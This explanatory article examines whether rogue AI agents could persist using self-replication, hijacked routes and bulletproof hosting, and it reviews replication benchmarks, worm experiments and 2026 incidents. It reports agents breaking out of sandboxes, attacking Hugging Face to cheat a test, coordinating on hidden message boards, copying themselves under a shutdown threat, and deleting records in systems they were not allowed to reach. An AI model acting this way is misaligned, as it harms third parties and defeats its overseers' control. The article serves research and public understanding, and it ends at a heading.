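# Could rogue AI agents persist using hijacked routes and bulletproof hosting?

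## What would an AI agent need to keep running without its developer?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, for a computer to carry out. The company that developed the model or the customer operating the agent can normally stop it by ending the program, closing the account or switching off the server. A rogue agent acts on its own against the intent of its developer and operator. It persists if it keeps running while the people responsible are trying to stop it.

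Criminals have tried for decades to keep their systems online despite efforts to shut them down. Some of their networks of compromised home devices have stayed online for years, as have some of the hosting firms that rent them servers and ignore the police. Whether an AI agent could do the same depends first on what it needs to run and who can take those things away.

### Where the question came from

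The idea took its present shape in 2023 at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. A system has this capability to the extent that it can do all of the following without help:

- earn an income, whether from freelance jobs or from crime online;
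- turn its earnings, or anything else it has, into additional computing power;
- set up its own weights and supporting software on further machines, and improve itself;
- recognise that a strategy is failing and adopt another.

Weights are the stored numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model. METR's definition deliberately does not require that a system be able to steal its own weights from its developer. METR wanted a threshold that would still be useful if a person had already stolen the weights or they had leaked, since the remaining question would then be what the model could do outside its developer's control.

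The worry about ARA is that a system capable of it would be very hard to put limits on. To judge the risk of an ordinary product, its developer can count the copies and watch what they do. Kinniment and colleagues argued that assessing a system that multiplies outside human control means considering years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, which could spend their earnings on making more. Even simple crimes such as blackmail might do serious harm at that scale. This was a distant prospect in 2023, when METR's agents completed only the easiest of twelve test tasks, all of which METR had chosen to be easier than ARA itself.

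Later tests divided the capability in a similar way. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, groups the tasks in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* under headings that include obtaining resources, obtaining weights, replicating onto computing power and persistence. The report includes the theft of weights, which METR had left out, as a separate step.

Of the abilities an agent would need, self-replication is the one people most often test separately. An AI system self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of a model and its supporting software on another machine. Some researchers use the word more loosely. *SOCK* (2025), a self-replication benchmark, also counts a copy made on the same machine, but notes that a copy on a second machine is much more complex and more relevant to risk. Only a copy on a second machine helps much with persistence, because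 switching off a server stops every copy running on it.

For about three years, mostly specialists discussed this subject. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reported his warning that a more capable swarm could seize computers across the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how the incidents of those months spread such fears to a much wider public. AI safety researchers largely read the events as a crisis of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Many security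 specialists were unconvinced. One of them, Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify, told Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that it would be more useful to ask what "take over" means operationally.

### What counts as going rogue

The word "rogue" is disputed. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, quotes the computing professor Vishal Misra, who said the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and blamed lax security around the tests. Fortune (2026) reported a similar objection to descriptions of a case at Anthropic. The critics are right that the word suggests a will to rebel, but the definition above doesn't require one. An agent that breaks into a company's servers to score well on a test meets that definition because people set its goal but did not intend its methods.

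The objection does matter for persistence, because an agent that breaks rules to finish a task may have no reason to keep running once the task is over. Evidence that agents overstep their limits is therefore not by itself evidence that they would resist being shut down.

The term also doesn't cover a criminal who uses a model as a tool, because in that case the operator gets what they want. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) makes the same distinction, classifying loss of control as a malfunction and cyberattacks as malicious use.

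News reports have used "rogue" and "escaped" for several different kinds of event. Oliver Sourbut (2026) distinguishes four in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, arguing that people who confuse them talk past each other and may overreact to some dangers while neglecting others.

**Breaking in** is unauthorised access to someone else's system. Human criminals do this every day. Sourbut estimates that it costs trillions of dollars a year worldwide, but considers the problem largely manageable. An agent can break into a distant server while its own model keeps running in its developer's data centre.

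**Breaking out** means getting past the limits of a test environment, often called a sandbox, for instance by reaching the open internet from a machine that should have no access to it. This is a failure of containment, which means keeping an AI system within the machines and permissions its operator gave it. Again, the model can do this without moving to another machine.

**Full escape** happens when the model runs on hardware that its developer does not control. It is the only one of the four in which the developer can no longer shut the model down.

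In **insider infiltration**, an agent runs unnoticed on a company's own machines. The company could still shut it down, but the agent keeps running because nobody knows there is a reason to stop it.

As of October 2026, Sourbut said that break-ins and breakouts had already happened, while full escape and insider infiltration were still hypothetical, though perhaps near. The Hugging Face incident combined a breakout with a break-in, but it was not a full escape.

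Although the insider case is hypothetical, researchers have studied it. METR published a study in 2026 of what it calls rogue deployments inside AI companies, and Vermes, in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, quotes its expectation that their "plausible robustness" would increase substantially within months. Robert Wiblin, who discussed the study at length, traces a model's motive for starting one to training. Developers reward models for solving hard problems by whatever means they find, or at least for convincing people that they have solved them. Extra computing power is useful for almost any hard problem, so a model would have a motive to take more of it. We can't infer from this motive how long an agent could keep that computing power against opposition.

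### Calling a model and holding one

How easily a developer can stop an agent depends on where the model runs. An agent has two parts: the model and a much smaller program around it, called scaffolding. In METR's tests, described by Kinniment and colleagues, the scaffolding sent the model a text with the goal and the available actions. The model replied with text that named the next action and could include reasoning. The scaffolding carried out that action on a computer, added the result to the text so far, and sent it all back to the model. This repeated until the task was finished or the agent got stuck.

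In those tests the model sat behind an API, an interface that lets a program send text to the developer's servers and receive the model's output. Most commercial agents work like this. The scaffolding can run on almost any cheap computer, and an agent could in principle copy it to a hundred machines, but every copy would need the developer's servers for its next step, so all hundred would stop if the developer closed the account. Security specialists told Sabin that this gives commercial models a chokepoint where a company can monitor activity and cut it off. Anthropic has already seen a number of malicious users switch to openly available models after Claude's safeguards got in their way.

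An agent with its own copy of the weights does not depend on its developer in this way. If the developer keeps the weights secret, someone or something must first copy them out of a guarded data centre. No theft is needed for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights and run them without the developer's servers.

In this second route, an agent built on a closed commercial model might set up an open-weight model on another machine and give it the agent's instructions and notes. The closed model stays where it was, but a different model now pursues the same goal, perhaps less ably, and closing the original account would not stop it. The change of model may matter little to someone trying to end the activity, but it matters a good deal to someone trying to predict what the new agent will do.

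Running an AI agent outside its developer's servers costs money, because large models need specialised processors and a lot of memory for as long as they run. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that an attacker with an open model still has to pay for computing power. Lee called the constraint, whether it is the API or the cost of computing, "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

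An agent without its developer would need computing power to run the model, an internet address to send and receive data, and a way to pay for both unless it takes them without permission. Anyone who rents a server legitimately normally gets the computing power and the address together, but then depends on a hosting company that can switch the server off, a network that can stop carrying its traffic, and a payment firm that can refuse to process the next payment.

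### How the internet finds a machine

The address is probably the least familiar of these needs. Every machine that exchanges data over the internet uses a numerical address, either its own or one it shares with others behind the same router. In the older and still very common version of the system, an address is 32 binary digits, which people write as four numbers between 0 and 255, such as 203.0.113.25. This allows about 4.3 billion addresses.

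Organisations receive addresses in blocks. An address block, or prefix, is a contiguous range of addresses that a network announces as one route. The notation 203.0.113.0/24 means that the first 24 binary digits are fixed and the remaining eight can vary, which gives 2⁸, or 256, addresses. Five regional registries allocate the blocks and keep public records of who holds them, but they do not carry the traffic.

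Networks carry internet traffic. A network, or autonomous system, is a set of internet addresses under one operator, with its own number in the routing system. Telephone companies, universities, cloud providers and small hosting firms are among the tens of thousands of networks. No network connects directly to all the others, so most buy access to the rest of the internet from another network, called an upstream provider. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol, or BGP, to exchange information about which address blocks they can reach.

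In an invented example, Alder is a small hosting firm with network number 64500 and the address block 203.0.113.0/24. Its upstream provider is Birch, number 64501. Birch also connects to Cedar, number 64502, which sells internet access to households. (The addresses and network numbers come from ranges reserved for examples.) Alder announces its block to Birch. Birch records that Alder can deliver traffic for the block, puts its own number in front of Alder's and passes the announcement on to Cedar, which does the same.

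| From | To | Block | Path in the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Birch | 203.0.113.0/24 | 64500 |
| Birch | Cedar | 203.0.113.0/24 | 64501, 64500 |
| Cedar | Cedar's customer networks | 203.0.113.0/24 | 64502, 64501, 64500 |

When a household on Cedar's network opens a website at 203.0.113.25, Cedar looks up the address block, finds that the path leads through Birch, and hands the data over. Birch passes it to Alder, which delivers it to the server. The reply travels back along a route that Cedar has announced for the household's address. If a second neighbour had also announced the website's block to Cedar, Cedar's routers would have chosen between the two paths according to its commercial preferences and, if those were equal, would usually have taken the path through fewer networks.

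Suppose Birch drops Alder as a customer. Birch withdraws the route, Cedar removes it from its tables, and unless Alder has another provider, its servers become unreachable from the internet within minutes. The servers still have power and run their programs, but they receive no data from outside, including replies to anything they send. An agent on one of those servers would be cut off from its instructions, its accounts and any copies elsewhere without anyone touching the machine.

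Basic BGP cannot check whether an announcement is true. If a fourth network announced Alder's block as its own, some neighbours might accept the claim and send it traffic meant for Alder. This is a route hijack, in which a network announces an address block, or a path to it, without the right to do so. Many operators now guard against the simplest kind with route origin validation, which checks announcements against signed records of which network may announce which block.

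### Botnets, bulletproof hosting and takedowns

A botnet is a large number of compromised devices that one operator controls through a command server, which the devices contact for instructions. The devices' owners usually notice nothing and keep paying for the electricity and internet connection. In March 2026, the US Department of Justice and the German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices in total, according to 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese explainer on Amodei's warning. Most of the devices were cameras, digital video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. The operators had sold access to other criminals and used the devices in hundreds of thousands of attacks of the kind that flood a website with traffic until ordinary visitors cannot reach it.

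Bulletproof hosting is server rental from an operator who promises to ignore abuse complaints and police requests. Customers often pay more than they would for ordinary hosting because they are also paying for the operator's refusal to shut down their servers.

A takedown is a coordinated action that seizes or disconnects a criminal service's infrastructure. Police may confiscate servers, a court may order domain names transferred, or upstream providers may stop carrying a network's traffic, as Birch did with Alder.

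## What have tests of AI self-replication shown?

A takedown works when a criminal service runs on a limited number of machines that investigators can find. An agent that kept setting up new copies of itself would be harder to remove, because investigators would have to find every copy. Researchers can test this ability on isolated machines. The early tests either scored individual steps of self-replication or gave the agent a machine to copy itself to. Since May 2026, researchers have also published experiments in which the agent had to break into a machine before copying itself there.

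### Testing the steps separately

RepliBench, a benchmark that the AI Security Institute published in 2025, has 20 evaluations of a model's ability to obtain resources and model weights, replicate itself and persist. The tasks are simplified versions of real ones, such as buying computing power from a cloud company or passing a financial firm's identity checks. On the 11 evaluations the institute uses to track progress, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time.

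Progress was uneven across the four parts. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to set up copies on new machines and to keep access to those machines. Those two weaknesses matter most for persistence, because a rented server is of little use to an agent that can't get a model running on it or soon loses access to it.

High scores on separate tasks can also overstate an agent's ability to complete the whole process. If an agent had an independent 60% chance of succeeding at each of four steps, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴), though retries would raise that figure. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that RepliBench never tests the steps in one continuous run. They add that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from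 early 2025, scored above 50% in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but on a lenient measure that needs only one success in ten attempts. The AI Security Institute itself warns in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate, or that it would try to without being asked.

### Copying to a machine the agent could already use

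In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI agents could make complete copies of themselves. They built 32 agents on different open-weight models, gave each one access to a second machine, and told it to copy itself there without telling it how. A trial succeeded if the copy ran separately from the original and answered requests.

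Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once in ten trials. The smallest successful models had about 14 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights, and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose with size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. However, the second machine was a virtual machine on the same physical server, and the agent did not have to find it, pay for it or break into it.

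In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because they consider the results of Pan's experiment and RepliBench to conflict. Much of the conflict comes from the difference in tasks. Pan and colleagues supplied the machine and asked for one working copy, whereas RepliBench also covers getting resources and keeping them. The review appeared in October 2026, but they searched for studies only up to August 2025, so their rating leaves out all the experiments in which agents broke into the next machine.

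### Breaking into the next machine

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a safety research group, published the first of those experiments in May 2026. In each run, an agent on one machine had to break into another, install a model and its supporting software, and start the model. The researchers told the agent to do this and then left it alone. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

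Four of the tested models belong to Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. These had to copy themselves, and three succeeded at least once. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, which stay on Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers, so agents running on those models had to install a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead.

| Model running the agent | Model copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
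|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
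| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

The success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Counting refusals as failures lowers GPT-5.4's rate from 33% to 15% and Qwen3.5-122B's from 19% to 7%. Air and colleagues did not find refusals a dependable safeguard, because the Qwen models accepted some descriptions of the task and rejected others. The samples are also small, so Qwen3.6-27B's 16 successes in 48 runs are compatible with a true rate between about 22% and 47%, which overlaps with the range for the larger Qwen3.5-122B.

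The Claude models improved almost entirely at the steps after the break-in, which was too easy to show differences between them. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, and Opus 4.5 did so in all 37 runs it did not refuse, but together they produced only eight working copies. Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, took control in 35 of 36 runs and produced 29 working copies. It was much better at setting up a model on a new machine, one of the steps the best models of 2025 had struggled with in RepliBench.

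Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They saved the machines on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself and started new runs from there. Without refusals, 10 of 114 runs produced a second-generation copy and 6 of 94 a third-generation one. Multiplying the three success rates gives roughly a one in a thousand chance of spreading through three machines with one attempt at each. But copies can try again, and many can work at once. Their number grows if each makes, on average, more than one copy before somebody shuts it down. The experiment could not measure that because nobody was trying to shut the copies down.

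For a separate demonstration, the team rented four virtual machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on the first. The model copied itself to the second machine, and its copies continued to the third and fourth without human help. Spreading to the other three machines took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The team then ended the experiment while the last copy was still working.

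The conditions favoured the agents. Air and colleagues built each target with one easy weakness and no defences, and they told the agent which machine to attack. Every target had processors able to run the model, which few servers on the internet have. The researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding vulnerable machines with suitable processors. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, called such test environments "like soft jelly in many cases" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

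Size is another difficulty. The files for Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, and specialists interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving so much data across a monitored network would probably attract attention. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine at organisations that run AI models, and note that a copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder. But that median covers all kinds of intrusions, many of them far less conspicuous than a new AI model running on someone's server, so it probably overstates how long a copy would go unnoticed.

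### A worm that adapts its attacks

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine. Earlier worms, such as WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, had a fixed set of attacks, and owners could stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks used. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes an experimental worm that uses an open-weight model to devise an attack for each machine it encounters. The team, led from the University of Toronto, has withheld the technical details and did nothing to make the worm hard to detect.

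The researchers released the worm in 15 experiments on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, office computers and small connected devices. Each experiment ran for seven days without human direction. On average, the worm gained control of 23.1 machines and set up a working copy of its agent program on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. In two experiments, it reached a seventh generation of copies.

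Just under a third of individual attempts (306 of 954 across all the experiments) produced a working copy. The worm still reached most of the network because different copies kept returning to machines where earlier attempts had failed. Palisade's table gives the success rate of a single attempt, so it is a poor guide to how far a group of copies could spread if nobody interfered.

Guan and colleagues also included three machines with flaws that became public only after the model was trained. The worm read published information about the flaws and gained control in 41 of 67 attempts. Patching a flaw still stops the worm from using it, but owners would have less time to do so than they had with WannaCry, which appeared months after a patch was available for the main flaw it exploited.

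Most of the copies did not contain a model because the researchers had a limited number of processors. In the main experiments, every copy sent its requests to models on shared machines that the team ran. The team tested full self-replication separately, on machines with their own processors, where the worm installed both the model and the agent in 22 of 32 attempts. The team also wrote software for the copying step after finding that the model made too many errors without it.

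The network had no antivirus software or active firewalls, and every machine had at least one planted weakness and could reach all the others. Even so, the worm needed about five days to reach half the machines, because the model had to work through hundreds of requests for each target. Guan and colleagues note that this gives defenders more time than they have with conventional worms, though faster processors and more efficient models would shorten that time.

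### Smaller models

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reported a newer experiment that Anthropic published on 12 October. The company made eight cloud machines behave like Android devices and put a worm on one, with instructions to find the others, copy itself and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller open-weight models could do many of the steps but never completed the whole sequence. A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), adds that models stronger than GLM-5.2 also completed the sequence, and that Anthropic had removed some security steps.

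Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's own software had launched the worm, that the worm had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The experiment therefore offers little evidence about whether a model can break into real devices. It does test whether a model can install itself repeatedly once it has access, and Anthropic reported that the small models still fell short of this.

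Anthropic expects a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, based on how quickly small open-weight models have been improving, though this could happen earlier or later. The company also found that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

### Ability and inclination

In the experiments by Palisade, the Toronto-led team and Anthropic, people told the agents to spread. The results show what the agents could do, but not whether they would have tried without being told. This hardly matters for criminals, who can give the instruction themselves. A rogue agent, however, would need its own reason to copy itself, even if only to help it finish a task.

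In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tried to measure this inclination. They tested 21 models as agents managing an online service on a group of machines, with instructions that did not mention replication. In one setting, the service became overloaded and the agent had to restore it to normal. In the other, the agent had to keep the service available while an automatic process kept shutting down the agent's own running instances.

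The researchers ran ten trials of each model in each setting. They recorded the overuse rate, which is the share of trials in which an agent created more copies than the task required.

| Model | Overuse rate, overloaded service | Overuse rate, threat of termination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
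| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the models had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication, and that a threat to an agent's survival can trigger it. The results for the Claude models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 fit the second conclusion, but three of the other models in the table made excess copies less often under threat. The task could also explain the copying. The agent was told to keep the service running while its instances disappeared, so creating new ones was an obvious way to comply, whether or not it was trying to preserve itself.

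These copies also fell short of full self-replication. The agents started extra instances of a service on machines they already had permission to manage, which is an ordinary part of running an online service. The closed models ran on their companies' servers throughout, so their weights never moved.

A variation on the overload test comes closer to isolating a survival motive. Zhang and colleagues forbade the agents to use the group's computing resources, then kept the ban and warned that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in nine of ten trials without the ban, two with the ban alone, and three with both the ban and the threat. A difference of one trial is too small to support a conclusion about self-preservation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no copies under the ban, with or without the threat. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models all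 complied, but their results show that Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in every trial despite the ban.

Other experiments have produced clearer attempts, under conditions designed to provoke them. Pan and colleagues describe cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task discovered a plan to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and others on Claude 3 Opus. After training on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, the model tried to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for self-preservation in general as "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but comes from tests with significant limitations.

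The AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempt at self-replication in its own evaluations, even as the models' measured ability rose from 5% to 60%, according to Air and colleagues. They accept that current models may have no lasting motive to copy themselves. But they expect training on longer tasks to make such a motive more likely, because an agent is more likely to finish a long task if it keeps running and controls more resources. None of these experiments tested that prediction.

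## What have AI agents done outside their test environments?

In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic used other organisations' computers without permission. Nobody had told them to copy themselves or stay online, so their behaviour is some evidence of what agents do unprompted, which most tests of self-replication can't provide. In each case, restrictions on what the agents could reach had failed. What we can learn about persistence from these cases depends on whose machines the agents used, whether they obtained computing power, addresses or money of their own, how long they went unnoticed, and what stopped them.

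### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Each agent had to use one particular flaw to obtain hidden text called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next using the agents' messages and transcripts, which OpenAI let them access. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased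 research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They had found other ways to produce the correct flags, but they expected an automatic scorer to check their methods too, so they attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about it. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so the attack did not improve their scores.

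The agents used other people's machines, although the models themselves stayed on OpenAI's hardware. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack. One agent set up a way to keep sending instructions to the Hugging Face servers. This resembles a botnet, except that the agents sending instructions still needed OpenAI's processors for every step.

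Addresses mattered too. Hugging Face rejected some of the agents' early requests as coming from bots, because they came from an OpenAI server.

Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, two days after they first ran commands on its servers. The attack was already fading by then. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators, had stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. Some of the remaining agents noticed that they had lost access. Two decided to wait, and another told the rest that its login no longer worked.

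OpenAI took longer to react. An alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents, which by then had administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. The next day, staff connected the activity to Hugging Face and blocked the test. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down everything running on that family of research models and locked away the weights, except for one little-used version that it had missed and shut down on 29 July.

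OpenAI had earlier opportunities to act. Agents had been leaving one another messages on its systems since May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity later that month. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they did not need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system, which wiped the message board, but new agents had set up another by 8 July. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes a similar recurrence on 19 July, when agents running on a different model found a key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator login.

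No single agent had to keep running for this activity to continue, because OpenAI kept launching new ones and some files outlasted the agents that wrote them. Wiping the board did not change the model, which OpenAI had trained during the weeks when an earlier board existed. The behaviour returned because OpenAI was unknowingly restarting it, so OpenAI could end it by no longer running the model.

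The agents showed little concern for their own survival. Wijk and colleagues found that some took part in experiments that could crash or end their own runs, because the results would help the others cheat. Agents acting as recruiters sometimes pressured them heavily to do so. An agent that put its own survival first would have refused. But a group that can lose members and carry on is harder to stop than a single agent, even if none of its members is trying to survive.

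### Message boards on public websites

In late August, researchers searched the internet for other signs of unauthorised agents. They told Reuters they had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, counted about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. They believe these agents were a different group from those that attacked Hugging Face.

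The agents had ordinary tasks that involved looking up information on the web. They used the wiki to save and share answers and to discuss how to get around their restrictions. The wiki gave them a free place outside OpenAI's systems to keep notes after a run had ended, but no processors on which to run a model.

Von Arx and colleagues also report that the agents used addresses belonging to two cloud companies and to Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Such an address shows where a connection passed through, but it doesn't show that an agent had rented a server there. The agents also set up regular signals to discover when they would be terminated. Knowing this could help them save notes in time, but the signals are not evidence that they tried to prevent termination.

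Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reports that the agents' activity on the wiki began on 11 May and fell to zero on 22 June, and presumes that OpenAI stopped it. The agents had noticed that the wiki's owner was deleting messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, points out that visitors from OpenAI's addresses came to the wiki just before the activity ended, and concludes that the company knew about it before the Hugging Face attack.

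OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). A spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and that the company had disclosed relevant incidents in good faith.

Reuters later reported that the agents had used at least ten sites besides the German wiki, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008 and the personal websites of two Polish technology workers. Volunteers then traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, but they could not link most of the new ones to a particular company. Many of the sites were obscure, so few people may have been around to notice.

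### The RubyGems packages

The agents probably also used RubyGems, a public repository where programmers download code packages. On 11 and 12 May, it received more than 2,000 packages in what a member of its security team called a major malicious attack. The Hacker News (2026) reported at the time that nobody knew who was behind the attack. RubyGems closed new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 packages.

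Four months later, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributed the packages to OpenAI's agents. Hundreds had "oai" in their names, and a language model appeared to have written the code. The names are weak evidence by themselves because anyone could have chosen them. Willison is more persuaded by the similarity to the wiki case, in which agents had retrieved the same kinds of files in similar ways and OpenAI had confirmed that the agents were its own.

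Many of the packages collected already public documents from British local government websites. To do this, the agents ran code on the machines of a separate service that publishes documentation for Ruby software. This gave them some of a third party's computing power, but only for small retrieval jobs. They also tried to steal RubyGems users' access keys, but Kitts and colleagues do not know whether the agents succeeded.

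Closing registrations stopped the uploads only temporarily. After RubyGems reopened registrations on 16 May, agents published five more packages later that month and another 83 on 18 June. A website can remove what agents have posted and block their accounts, but it can't stop a developer from running more agents. Outsiders didn't make a public case about who the developer of these agents was until September.

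### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident. Its later assessment covers seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. The models had instructions to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet.

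Only one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, is known to have looked for money. It needed a phone number to register an email address, and to pay for the number it tried to use login details for payment services and searched for cryptocurrency. Both attempts failed, but it found a free email service. It then published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used access from one of them to enter a security company's database.

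This shows that an agent may look for money when a task seems to require it. But Mythos 5 was trying to get a phone number to complete an exercise, and it never made a payment. An agent trying to stay online would need to keep paying for a server.

The other cases offer some evidence that the agents were not trying to keep going. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, although it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as part of the exercise. It downloaded user data and deleted records.

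Every case involved a single agent, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with others or hide evidence. Even so, the company did not discover January's Opus 4.6 run until August, because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it. A search of 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as severe as these. A run can finish in a day or two and leave records that nobody examines until much later, so the delay does not mean that an agent was active for seven months.

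Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related incident during testing by the AI Security Institute. The institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions online.

### An agent sent to mine cryptocurrency

In October 2026, an agent that a person had released sought computing power directly. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, reported that it looked for exposed language models to hijack and recruited other agents for a cryptocurrency mining operation. Miners earn coins by running calculations on computers, so mining on someone else's machines turns stolen computing power into money.

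Despite the headline, the mining agent was a criminal tool, not a rogue agent. It aimed to earn a steady income because a person had given it that goal. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents in the earlier incidents had little reason to seek one, since their developers were already paying for their computing power.

### Were the agents rogue?

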